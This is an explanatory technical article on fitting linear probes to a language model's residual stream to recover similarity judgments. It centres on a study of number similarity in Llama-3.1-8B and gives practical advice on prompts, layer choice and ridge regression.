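# Linear probes that read similarity judgments from a language model's residual stream

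## Residual streams, linear probes and similarity data

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input. Probes are a standard tool for studying large language models, whose internal activity consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers. Most probes predict a property of one thing, such as the part of speech of a word, but a probe can also predict a relation, such as the distance between two items. Researchers put both items into one prompt and fit the formula so that its output matches that distance. Running the probe on every pair in a set gives a table of distances, much like the tables psychologists have long collected from human subjects.

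Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, did this with whole numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Their probes' outputs correlated with the true distances between the numbers. The model may have compared the two numbers and stored the result, but such a correlation can also arise in less interesting ways. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what a probe reads and how much it can compute.

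### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It looks up a learned vector for each token, called the embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B that vector has 4,096 entries, and it passes through a stack of 32 layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something and adds the result. Marjieh and colleagues write the update for token position i at layer j as

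hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(j−1) + g(h₁(j−1), …, hᵢ(j−1))

where hᵢ(0) is the embedding and g is whatever the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. The value of the stream at one layer and one token position, for one prompt, is an activation.

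Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the function g as two steps. Attention first adds its output, giving u = h + a. A small feed-forward network (the MLP) then takes u as input and adds its own output, giving u + MLP(u). The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention as matching a query from the current position against a key from every position in view. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's content attention copies into the current stream.

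The inputs to g stop at position i, so the activation there can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In a prompt that names one number and then another, the activation at the first number therefore cannot contain information about the second, and the model can compare them only from the second number onward. The activation at the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a toy prompt containing the words "refund", "order" and "please", where the final vector mixes information from all of them in proportions that attention sets.

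Ding and Zhang describe the activation at the last prompt token as the only state from which the model can produce its next token. This is true at the last layer but too strong for an intermediate layer, because attention in the remaining layers can still read from earlier positions. The architecture also guarantees only that the final position can access information from earlier tokens, not that it holds any particular information. That position might represent each item separately, the result of comparing them, or little besides the rating the model is about to output.

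### Affine probes

An affine probe is a function w·h + b. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. Most authors call this a linear probe, although a strictly linear function has no added constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,096 weights and one constant. Training adjusts these numbers until the probe's output is close to the known answers on a set of examples. The language model is frozen, meaning its own parameters don't change.

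*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice in language research to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to successive layers of ResNet-50, an image model, and used each classifier to identify the object in the picture. The error rate fell at almost every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed.

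A layer cannot add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so the deep layers contain no more information than the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio explain that a probe measures how easy the information is to access. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A property is linearly decodable, in this sense, when an affine probe can predict it on examples held out from training.

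In the same paper, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit-recognition network, even though its weights were random and untrained. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training taught the network anything about the property.

A more flexible probe would usually score higher, but a simple one gives better evidence about the model. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may "learn the task" by itself, in which case its success reflects the probe's abilities and not the model's. Suppose an activation carries only log x along one direction and log y along another. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the distance between them, |log x − log y|, from those two values. An affine probe could return log x − log y but not its absolute value, because no fixed weighted sum can flip the sign whenever y is larger. If an affine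 probe got the distance right on every new pair, the model's own layers would almost certainly have computed the absolute value. Real probes are only roughly right, which leaves more room for other explanations.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) provides some experimental support for the preference for linear probes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on real linguistic labels and on random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective probes tested, but not always the most accurate. Probes with hidden layers did better on the harder task of recovering links between words in a sentence, so some of that information was present in a form that the simpler probes could not extract. Hewitt and Liang also found that, under default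 settings, every kind of probe, including linear ones, had far more capacity than it needed. Even a linear probe with 4,096 weights, which can compute only simple functions, can memorise a small training set.

Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the preference for weak probes. They argue that anyone who wants to know how much information a representation contains should use the most powerful probe available. That seems correct for that question, but it is less helpful for pairs. Two items usually determine the distance between them completely, so a strong enough probe could recover that distance from any activation that merely identified both items.

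### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view, an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature, and a probe that finds the right direction can read the feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) brought the hypothesis into wide use.

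The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about all features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, including days of the week arranged in a circle and, in several models, numbers arranged in a spiral during two-digit addition. They argue that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases shows how much the result depends on the choice of feature. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello did poorly (62–75%) at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

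Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer a reason why linear probes succeed so often. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, notably the step that turns the final activation into a prediction, and any feature the model reads that way has to sit in a fixed subspace. To test this, they trained a small transformer on a modular arithmetic problem and replaced the usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The failure of a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information. Their theorem covers only features that the model itself reads linearly, and it would take experiments to find out whether the distance between two items is such a feature.

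### Similarity tables and maps

Psychologists cannot inspect a person's mental representation of colours or animals, so they study it indirectly. The experimenter picks a set of items, asks for a similarity rating of every pair, and enters the ratings in a table with one row and one column per item. Fifty items give 1,225 distinct pairs. The experimenter deliberately doesn't specify in what respect the items should be similar. As Marjieh and colleagues explain, this leaves the respondent to impose a structure, which is what the experimenter wants to see.

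Similarity ratings are not strictly distances. The university course text *Distance, Similarity, and Multidimensional Scaling, Self-Organizing Maps* points out that a rating may depend on which item came first, whereas the distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A. A common remedy is to ask for the rating in both orders and average the two, as Marjieh and colleagues did with language models.

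Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a large table of dissimilarities into a map, which is easier to read. It places the items as points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. Suppose the dissimilarity is 3 between a violin and a cello, 4 between the cello and a trumpet, and 5 between the violin and the trumpet. Three points at the corners of a right-angled triangle reproduce these values exactly. If the 5 were a 7, the points would lie on a straight line. If it were a 9, no arrangement would fit, because the direct distance from violin to trumpet can't be more than the 7 units through the cello, and the map would have to distort at least one of the distances.

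Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the method practical for ratings in 1962. There is no known rule for converting a rating of 0.8 into a length, and the computer program he described in *The Analysis of Proximities* did not need one. It assumed only that ratings change in a consistent direction as distance grows, and it searched for the smallest number of dimensions in which the points would fit. The order of the ratings leaves the points little freedom to move, because fifty points on a flat map have only 100 coordinates, while the table ranks 1,225 pairs. Shepard (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, showed that drawing the same data as trees or clusters brings out other aspects of it.

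### Three ways to get a similarity table from a model

With a language model a researcher can ask for ratings, as with a person, but can also look inside.

| Method | What goes in | Trained part | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for ratings | One prompt containing both items | None | A rating, as text |
| Pair readout | The last-token activation from one prompt containing both items | The weights w and constant b, fitted to known distances | A predicted distance |
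| Compare item activations | Two activations, each from a prompt containing one item | None for plain cosine similarity; a linear map for a metric probe | A similarity or distance between two vectors |

The methods differ widely in how many model runs they need. Asking for ratings and using a pair readout both take one run for every pair. Marjieh and colleagues needed a million comparisons per model to cover the numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, which cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing item activations can take as little as one run per item, so 5,000 prompts are enough to compare all of the roughly 12.5 million pairs among 5,000 words.

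The methods also produce different similarity tables. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 common nouns. They computed the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the activations for each pair of words. They also built tables from the models' behaviour. In one task, a model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. The researchers counted two cues as similar when the model made similar choices for them. The table from this task correlated with the activation table at .43 on average across models, layers and prompts, which means that the two tables share less than a fifth of their variance. A table from free word association correlated with the activation table at only .18.

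A model's answers can also disagree with a probe on the same prompt. Ding and Zhang gave models 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicted common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Affine classifiers at the last prompt token recovered the answer that the prompt supported with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The probes also depended on the wording. When Ding and Zhang fitted a probe to one phrasing of the questions and applied it to others, accuracy averaged 67.2%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

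For pairs, the most important difference is where the comparison happens. When a researcher takes the cosine between two separate activations, neither activation contains any trace of the other item, and the comparison happens in the researcher's formula. A pair readout has no such formula, so any comparison must happen in the model, somewhere in the layers before the probe. This makes the method attractive, but it also means that researchers need to check whether the model compares the items at all.

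Unlike cosine similarity, the pair readout w·h + b does not guarantee that similarity is the same in both directions or that an item is perfectly similar to itself. It can return one distance for 200 and 300 and another for 300 and 200, a negative distance, or a positive distance between a number and itself. Any regularity in its table of distances must come from the activations or the training. The training pushes towards one particular table, because the researcher chose the target distance in advance and fitted the weights to reproduce it.

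## The reference experiment: number similarity in Llama-3.1-8B

A string of digits can stand for a quantity or serve as a label. For example, 911 might be a number of people or the American emergency telephone number, whose size means nothing. Language models learn from text that contains both uses, and Marjieh and colleagues wanted to know how the models represent numbers as a result. They chose one target distance for numbers as quantities and another for numbers as strings. They first used these distances to explain similarity ratings that six models gave as text, and then trained probes for both distances on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

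### The two distances

The Log-Linear distance is 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|). For positive numbers this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, while 500 and 510 are only 0.02 apart. The measure comes from research on human number perception and reflects that people represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Zero has no logarithm, so Marjieh and colleagues added 0.0001 to every number first, which puts zero more than 0.999 away from every other number, including 1.

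The Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string of digits into another. For whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some pairs are close in Levenshtein distance but far apart in numerical value, or the reverse.

| Pair | Log-Linear distance | Levenshtein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 199 and 200 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 500 and 510 | 0.02 | 1 |
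| 100 and 200 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 and 200 | 0.9 | 1 |

### Ratings from six models

The six models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. Marjieh and colleagues prompted each model to rate how similar two numbers were, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar), and to reply with only the rating. The two numbers followed on separate lines, and the last line was "Rating:". They ran every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer each time.

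The experiment stops at 999 because all six models encode each whole number up to that point as a single token. This rules out one trivial source of string similarity. If a model split 100 and 200 into pieces, the two prompts would share the piece "00". With single tokens, 100 and 200 are unrelated vocabulary entries, so any information the model has about their digits must come from training.

Plotted as a square grid, the ratings were highest along the diagonal, where the two numbers are close in size. Fainter lines ran parallel to the diagonal, like those in a grid of Levenshtein distances. In GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the band along the diagonal broke into blocks.

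To measure the two influences, Marjieh and colleagues converted each distance into a similarity (1 minus the distance divided by its maximum), put everything on a common scale and fitted the formula

rating = α + β · (Levenshtein similarity) + γ · (Log-Linear similarity)

to each model's ratings. They scored the fit with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for. The average over the six models was .726. They then repeated the whole exercise with two changed prompts. One wrapped each number in int( ), which is programming notation for a whole number, and the other wrapped it in str( ), the notation for a piece of text.

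| Wording of the prompt | Both distances | Log-Linear alone | Levenshtein alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain numbers | .73 | .61 | .21 |
| int( ) | .72 | .65 | .16 |
| str( ) | .62 | .41 | .31 |

The separate R² values add up to more than the combined one because the two distances overlap, since numbers that share digits also tend to be closer in size. Subtracting one distance's R² from the combined R² gives a better idea of what the other contributes. Adding Levenshtein distance to Log-Linear distance raises R² by about .12 with plain numbers, .08 with int( ) and .21 with str( ). The wording therefore changes the balance in the expected direction, but both distances still contribute. Even with str( ), which strongly suggests that the items are text, numerical distance explains more of the variation in the ratings than edit distance does.

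The results differ widely between the models behind these averages. For Llama-3.1-70B, Log-Linear distance alone explained about .78 of the variation and Levenshtein distance alone about .11. For GPT-4o, the figures were .43 and .36. Marjieh and colleagues give confidence intervals only about .002 wide for the averages, but these intervals come from resampling a very large set of pairs and measure only variation from the choice of pairs. A different prompt or a different set of six models could change the averages much more.

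A few more checks support the basic pattern. Replacing Log-Linear distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the combined R² from .726 to .567, so the logarithmic form fits the ratings much better. Asking GPT-4o how "close" the numbers were, rather than how "similar", made its ratings more numerical, though the string-like diagonals remained. At a temperature of 0.7, where answers vary from run to run, the correlation between new and old ratings ranged from .787 to .956 across models. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the noisier models, with a correlation of .831 and the largest average change, about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale.

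Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers in base 4 and base 8 for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. They reasoned that if a model relies on edit distance, the effect should persist in an unfamiliar notation. It did, and it grew in two of the models. For Llama-3.1-70B in base 4, Levenshtein distance alone explained about .37 of the variance and Log-Linear distance about .34, whereas in base 10 Log-Linear distance explained more. This is limited evidence about ordinary numbers, because a model that can't reliably convert a string like 33213 (999 in base 4) has little to go on except the digits.

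Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, repeated the number task with twelve models on the range from 1525 to 2524. They used a slightly different numerical distance, |log x − log y| without the exponential. This distance explained .76 of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's ratings, against .40 for Levenshtein distance. For GPT-4o the figures were .63 and .53. Neither distance usefully predicted the ratings of two smaller Llama models, with one and three billion parameters. When the prompt called the items years instead of numbers, the figure for numerical distance in Llama-3.1-8B fell from .76 to .55, another case of a prompt's wording changing the mix of numerical and string similarity in the ratings.

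String similarity also affects embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of them in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*. In most, the similarity between phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" followed the overlap in characters more closely than the difference in physical length. Both models they examined in detail placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

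### Training the probes

A model could produce string-like ratings from many kinds of internal state, so Marjieh and colleagues looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They studied only one because of the computation required. Llama-3.1-8B is the smallest of the three models described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 32 layers, while the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and activation vectors twice as long.

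They used the same similarity prompt as before, with one adjustment for the chat format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expects text divided into a user's turn and an assistant's turn. The question and the two numbers went into the user's turn, and Marjieh and colleagues placed "Rating:" at the start of the assistant's turn, as though the model had already begun its reply. They recorded the activation at the colon. (Their main text once gives this word as "Result:", but the printed prompt and the appendix both have "Rating:".)

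In the later layers, the activation at the colon probably contains something close to the coming rating. A probe that only picked up this rating could probably reach a high correlation with Log-Linear distance. Li and colleagues found an R² of .76 between this model's ratings and logarithmic distance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .87, but the comparison is loose because they used a different number range and formula.

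Marjieh and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 999 and recorded the activations for each pair at all 32 layers. They used 9,500 of the pairs to train the integer probe to predict Log-Linear distance and the string probe to predict Levenshtein distance. The researchers trained both probes, which were affine, with the standard Adam optimizer for 100 passes through the training data.

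Marjieh and colleagues don't state which error measure they minimised in training or what learning rate they used. Li and colleagues, who later used the same form of probe on pairs of years in ten open models, minimised the mean squared error with a learning rate of 0.0001. Someone repeating the number experiment could reasonably start with those settings, or look in the code that Marjieh and colleagues released.

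Marjieh and colleagues trained probes at every layer, compared their correlations with the true distances on what they call the test set, and selected layer 25. At that layer, they also checked how the correlation changed with the number of training pairs. They don't say whether the final score includes the pairs used to choose the layer. If it does, layer 25 could look slightly better than it is.

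For the final evaluation, they ran the model on all 250,000 pairs of 500 numbers from the lower half of the range and applied the two layer-25 probes. They argue that success here is not trivial, because a linear map to the distance need not exist unless the model encodes the relevant information. They also note that a probe with about 4,096 parameters, fitted to 9,500 pairs, had to predict 250,000. This is a fair answer to the worry that the probe memorised the pairs, since only about 1% of the 250,000 could have been in the training data. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the probe memorised individual numbers, since almost all of them had appeared in other training pairs.

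### Correlations and maps

Marjieh and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, between the two probes and the two distances.

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Integer probe and Log-Linear distance (its target) | .917 |
| String probe and Levenshtein distance (its target) | .650 |
| Integer probe and Levenshtein distance | .393 |
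| String probe and Log-Linear distance | .527 |
| Integer probe and string probe | .667 |
| Log-Linear distance and Levenshtein distance | .266 |

These figures come from the preprint that Marjieh and colleagues posted in February 2025. The abstract in their NeurIPS listing makes the same claims but gives no probe results. They then published the paper under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Journal versions sometimes revise an analysis, so anyone who relies on the exact correlations should check them in the published version.

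The integer probe did well. Its outputs have a correlation of .917 with the true Log-Linear distances, so the two share about 84% of their variance. How impressive this is depends on how well a formula could do without comparing the two numbers, a baseline that Marjieh and colleagues do not report.

The string probe did much worse, sharing about 42% of its variance with its target. Its outputs correlated slightly more with those of the integer probe (.667) than with the distances it was trained to predict (.650). This may be partly due to how the target distances are distributed. Among random pairs from 0 to 999, roughly 70% have the maximum Levenshtein distance of 3, and only about 3% have a distance of 1. A training set of 9,500 pairs therefore contains only a few hundred that differ by a single edit, and these matter most for distinguishing string similarity from numerical similarity.

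Marjieh and colleagues also drew the outputs as grids and as MDS maps. The integer probe's grid has a broad band along the diagonal that widens as the numbers grow, as Log-Linear distance would predict, and faint parallel lines like those in the ratings. On its map, the numbers lie along a scale ordered by size. The string probe's map has no such scale, and numbers with similar digits tend to lie near each other. In the captions, Marjieh and colleagues call these maps the model's integer and string "subspaces". But MDS positioned the points on each map using a table of 250,000 probe outputs, so the maps don't establish whether anything in the activations has the same shape.

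### The "entangled" reading

Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the model has an "entangled" representation of numbers, which blends numerical and string-like similarity. They note that both distances are needed to explain the model's ratings, and that neither int( ) nor str( ) removes either one. They also cite the probes, each of which shows traces of the other's target distance. The integer probe's only target was Log-Linear distance, yet string-like lines appeared in its grid. Its correlation with Levenshtein distance was .393, while the two true distances correlate at only .266. The string probe's correlation with Log-Linear distance was .527.

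Marjieh and colleagues do not define entanglement formally, and the word could describe several situations. Llama-3.1-8B might represent the two distances along separate directions that neither probe finds cleanly, or it might represent only a single blended similarity. They describe the maps as evidence that the probes "nicely dissociate" the two subspaces, which fits the first situation better than the second. The cross-correlations could also come from ordinary probe errors, since the two targets are themselves correlated.

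Their proposed explanation is that a digit token's type is ambiguous to the model. They compare this to the ambiguity of a word like "bank", except that a digit's meanings belong to different symbol systems. They speculate that a model first assigns a token a type and then applies operations suited to that type, so a model that had classed 1 and 2 as strings might "add" them to get 12. The int( ) and str( ) results fit this idea, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model always computes two similarities and the wording only changes how it weighs them.

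Marjieh and colleagues contrast the logarithmic shape of these results with work by Zhu, Dai and Sui, whose linear probes recovered the values of numbers from models solving addition problems. They suggest that models default to a more human-like scale outside arithmetic. However, the probe results can't show that Llama-3.1-8B uses a logarithmic scale for numbers in general, because judging similarity is a very different task from addition and the target distances here were fixed in advance.

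### Choosing between test tubes

To test whether string similarity could cause mistakes in a more practical setting, Marjieh and colleagues asked all six models to choose between two test tubes of a compound. In one example, the target concentration is about 785 parts per million, and the tubes contain 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, which is 6 away from the target. The wrong answer, 685, is 100 away but differs from the target by a single digit.

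They generated these problems by a fixed rule. The wrong option was the target with its first digit lowered by one. The right option kept the first digit and changed the others. For three-digit numbers, the right option was therefore always within 88 of the target, while the wrong one was exactly 100 away. The rule produced 6,474 different three-digit problems and 9,995 five-digit ones. They gave the models each problem with the options in both orders.

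Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 36.86% of the three-digit problems and 47.03% of the five-digit ones, averaged over the two orders. Llama-3.1-70B had the next-highest error rates, 11.38% and 19.04%. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

Marjieh and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of string bias, which makes little difference for GPT-4o but is doubtful for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's error rate of 47.03% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Because there were only two options and the wrong one always had the more similar digits, the task can't distinguish a preference for similar strings from confusion about five-digit numbers. A third tube, far from the target in both size and digits, would have helped. The Llama models were also somewhat sensitive to the order of the options. Marjieh and colleagues reply that a general preference for one position would not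 produce different results for three and five digits, but such a difference could still come from confusion that grows with the length of the numbers.

The GPT-4o result also complicates the link between ratings and decisions. Among the models with published breakdowns, GPT-4o gave some of the more string-like similarity ratings, with Levenshtein distance alone explaining .36 of their variation. It explained only .11 for Llama-3.1-70B, yet that model made far more errors with the test tubes. A model can evidently give string-like answers to an open question about similarity and still compare quantities correctly when the task calls for it.

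### Limits that the authors name

Marjieh and colleagues probed only one small model, and they collected most of the ratings in a single run at temperature zero. They built the test-tube problems to expose string bias, so the error rates don't show how often the bias causes errors in everyday use. They also studied only numbers, although they suspect that code and special characters might show a similar conflict.

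They tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and they expected that such models might produce similarity judgments quite differently. The error rates come from 2024 models, so they are also a poor guide to what later models do.

Finally, Marjieh and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. They leave to future work whether changing an activation could push the model from treating a token as a number to treating it as a string. The probes can predict the distance between two numbers from layer 25, but without such an experiment, we don't know whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the directions they found to produce its ratings.

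## Setting up the data, fitting the probe and choosing a layer

Fitting a pair readout takes little computing power. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave models of seven or eight billion parameters 11,200 questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They trained affine probes at the last prompt token to predict log₂(a/b), where a and b are the two numbers. On a single graphics card, recording one model's activations took a few hours, and training and testing its probes took about 40 minutes.

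This stage is difficult because it involves a series of small choices. Most mistakes produce no error message, and the resulting correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The prompt and the token

In the number experiment, the probe reads the activation at the colon of "Rating:", which comes after both numbers and is the same token in every prompt. If the prompt ended with the second number instead, the activation would vary with that number's embedding as well as with anything the model had computed.

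Chat models use special tokens to mark where each turn in a prompt begins and ends, and these tokens differ between models. *Chat templates*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's software library, warns that a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong tokens. The library's function apply_chat_template inserts the right ones. To start the assistant's turn with "Rating:", a researcher enters it as an assistant message and turns on the option continue_final_message, which leaves the message open. Otherwise, the template would normally add a special token to close the turn, and the prompt would no longer end at the colon.

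It is also easy to insert special tokens twice when the function returns text and a separate step tokenizes it. Hugging Face recommends having the function tokenize the text too.

Prompts of different lengths cause another problem when they are run together, because the software pads the shorter ones. If the padding goes at the end, the last token of a short prompt is padding. Tsatsos (2026) put the padding at the start in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The number prompts all have the same length, because each number up to 999 is a single token, but prompts about animals or cities would vary in length. Printing a few complete prompts as tokens, just before they go into the model, reveals all of these mistakes.

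Each pair needs two prompts, one for each order. The true distance is the same in both orders, but the activation usually differs because the model can use the first number when processing the second, but not the reverse. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the two orders when they analysed ratings, and probe outputs can be averaged in the same way. A large difference between the two outputs suggests that the probe is reading something other than distance.

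Both prompts for a pair, one in each order, belong together in either the training set or the test set. If a researcher instead assigned 95% of the prompts to training at random, about 95% of the test prompts would have the same pair in the opposite order in the training set, with the same answer.

Using a single wording is convenient but limits what the probe can show. Yuchi and colleagues write that they should have varied the format of their prompts. They also fitted probes to Mistral-7B for the size of a single number. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of .56, and a probe trained on scientific notation reached only .34 on decimals. Keeping a second wording for testing takes little extra work and shows whether a pair readout has the same weakness.

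Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens in a prompt sometimes works better than using only the last token. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built linear probes for whether a prompt looks like a test or like a message from a real user. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then stayed near 0.5. When they averaged the scores over all the tokens in each prompt, the middle layers also separated the two kinds.

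Averaging the scores revealed a signal that the last token's score had not shown, but it only partly solved the problem. The averaged scores had an AUROC of about 0.3, which means that they ranked the prompts in the wrong order more often than not. The direction of the difference depended on which benchmark the test prompts came from, so the probe could not be relied on for a new benchmark.

For pairs, the last token's activation is a better default than an average over tokens. An average over the whole prompt includes activations that can't depend on both numbers. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tokens before the first number have the same activations in every prompt and add only a constant. The tokens between the two numbers can carry information only about the first. A better fallback is to average from the second number to the end, much as Tsatsos averaged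 over the last eight tokens. But this includes the activation at the second number itself, which makes it easier for a probe to score well by reading the items separately.

### The exact activation

A layer adds to the residual stream twice, once from attention and once from the MLP, so "the activation at layer 25" is ambiguous. It usually means the stream after both additions. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, recorded the last token's activations at that point in 24 models.

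Probes can be much less accurate when they are trained on the attention output, which is what attention adds to the residual stream, instead of the residual stream itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to identify the dictionary form of a word, such as *walk* for *walked*. In the middle layers, their accuracy was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention output.

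For Llama-3.1-8B, Hugging Face's library can return 33 vectors per token. Tsatsos checked the source code and found that entry 0 is the embedding and entries 1 to 31 are the raw residual stream after layers 1 to 31. Entry 32 is the last layer's output after a final normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each component by a fixed learned factor. The divisor changes from prompt to prompt, so an affine probe cannot undo the division. The normalisation alone may cause a jump or dip at the end of a layer curve. Anyone who wants the raw stream at that point has to capture the last layer's output directly.

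Papers also number layers differently. Tsatsos counts layers from zero, so his "layer 25" is entry 26. Marjieh and colleagues use layer 0 for the embedding, so their layer 25 would be entry 25, unless their code counts differently. Neighbouring layers often give similar scores, but reusing a probe's weights requires the right entry.

Storage can also affect the design. At 16 bits per value, activations from 32 layers take up about 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts and about 66 gigabytes for 250,000. It therefore makes sense to choose the layer using the smaller set and record only that layer for the full grid.

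### The target distances, by hand

Working out a few distances by hand is a good check on the code. Marjieh and colleagues give 331, 231 and 357 as an example of a test-tube problem, with 331 as the target.

The natural logarithms of 331 and 231 differ by 0.360, so their Log-Linear distance is 1 − exp(−0.360) = 0.302, which equals 1 − 231/331. Their Levenshtein distance is 1, because changing the first digit from 3 to 2 turns 331 into 231.

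The logarithms of 331 and 357 differ by 0.076, so their Log-Linear distance is 1 − 331/357, or 0.073. Their Levenshtein distance is 2 because the strings have the same length and differ in two places.

| Pair | Log-Linear distance | Levenshtein distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 331 and 231 | .302 | 1 |
| 331 and 357 | .073 | 2 |

Numerically, 357 is about a quarter as far from 331 as 231 is, but as a string it is twice as far. These values are also useful for detecting a common mistake, since code that uses base-10 logarithms returns .145 for the first pair.

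The simplest way to handle zero is to leave it out. It lies at a distance of about 1 from every other number only because the constant Marjieh and colleagues added, 0.0001, is so small. Adding 1 instead would put 0 and 1 at a distance of .5. The choice of constant hardly affects a correlation, since only about 0.2% of random pairs from 0 to 999 contain a zero, but it can distort a map.

Checking how the targets are distributed also helps. For random pairs from a range that starts near zero, the ratio of the smaller number to the larger is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Log-Linear distances therefore spread evenly over the whole scale, whereas most Levenshtein distances are 3. A researcher can give the string probe more to learn from by adding pairs that are one or two edits apart to the training set. The test set should keep its natural proportions, because changing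 them would also change the correlation.

A distance and a similarity work equally well as the target. If the similarity is 1 minus the distance, the regression returns the same weights with their signs reversed.

### Fitting the weights

Training the probe is a regression problem. Let hᵢ be the activation for training pair i and dᵢ the true distance. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

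Σᵢ (dᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum measures squared error. The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. Yuchi and colleagues used this formula with λ = 1 and, as is usual, did not penalise b.

The minimum has an exact solution. Subtract the average from each entry of the activations and from the distances, then put the activations into a matrix H with one row per pair and the distances into a column d. The weights are

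w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀd

where I is the identity matrix. The constant b is the average distance minus w applied to the average activation. Li and Subramani used a version of this formula without a constant to fit probes at every layer of 25 models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it requires solving a system of 4,096 equations, which takes a modern computer seconds.

The penalty applies equally to all 4,096 weights, which makes sense only if the entries of the activation have similar scales, and in some models they do not. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. An entry with huge values needs only a tiny weight, so the penalty has little effect on it.

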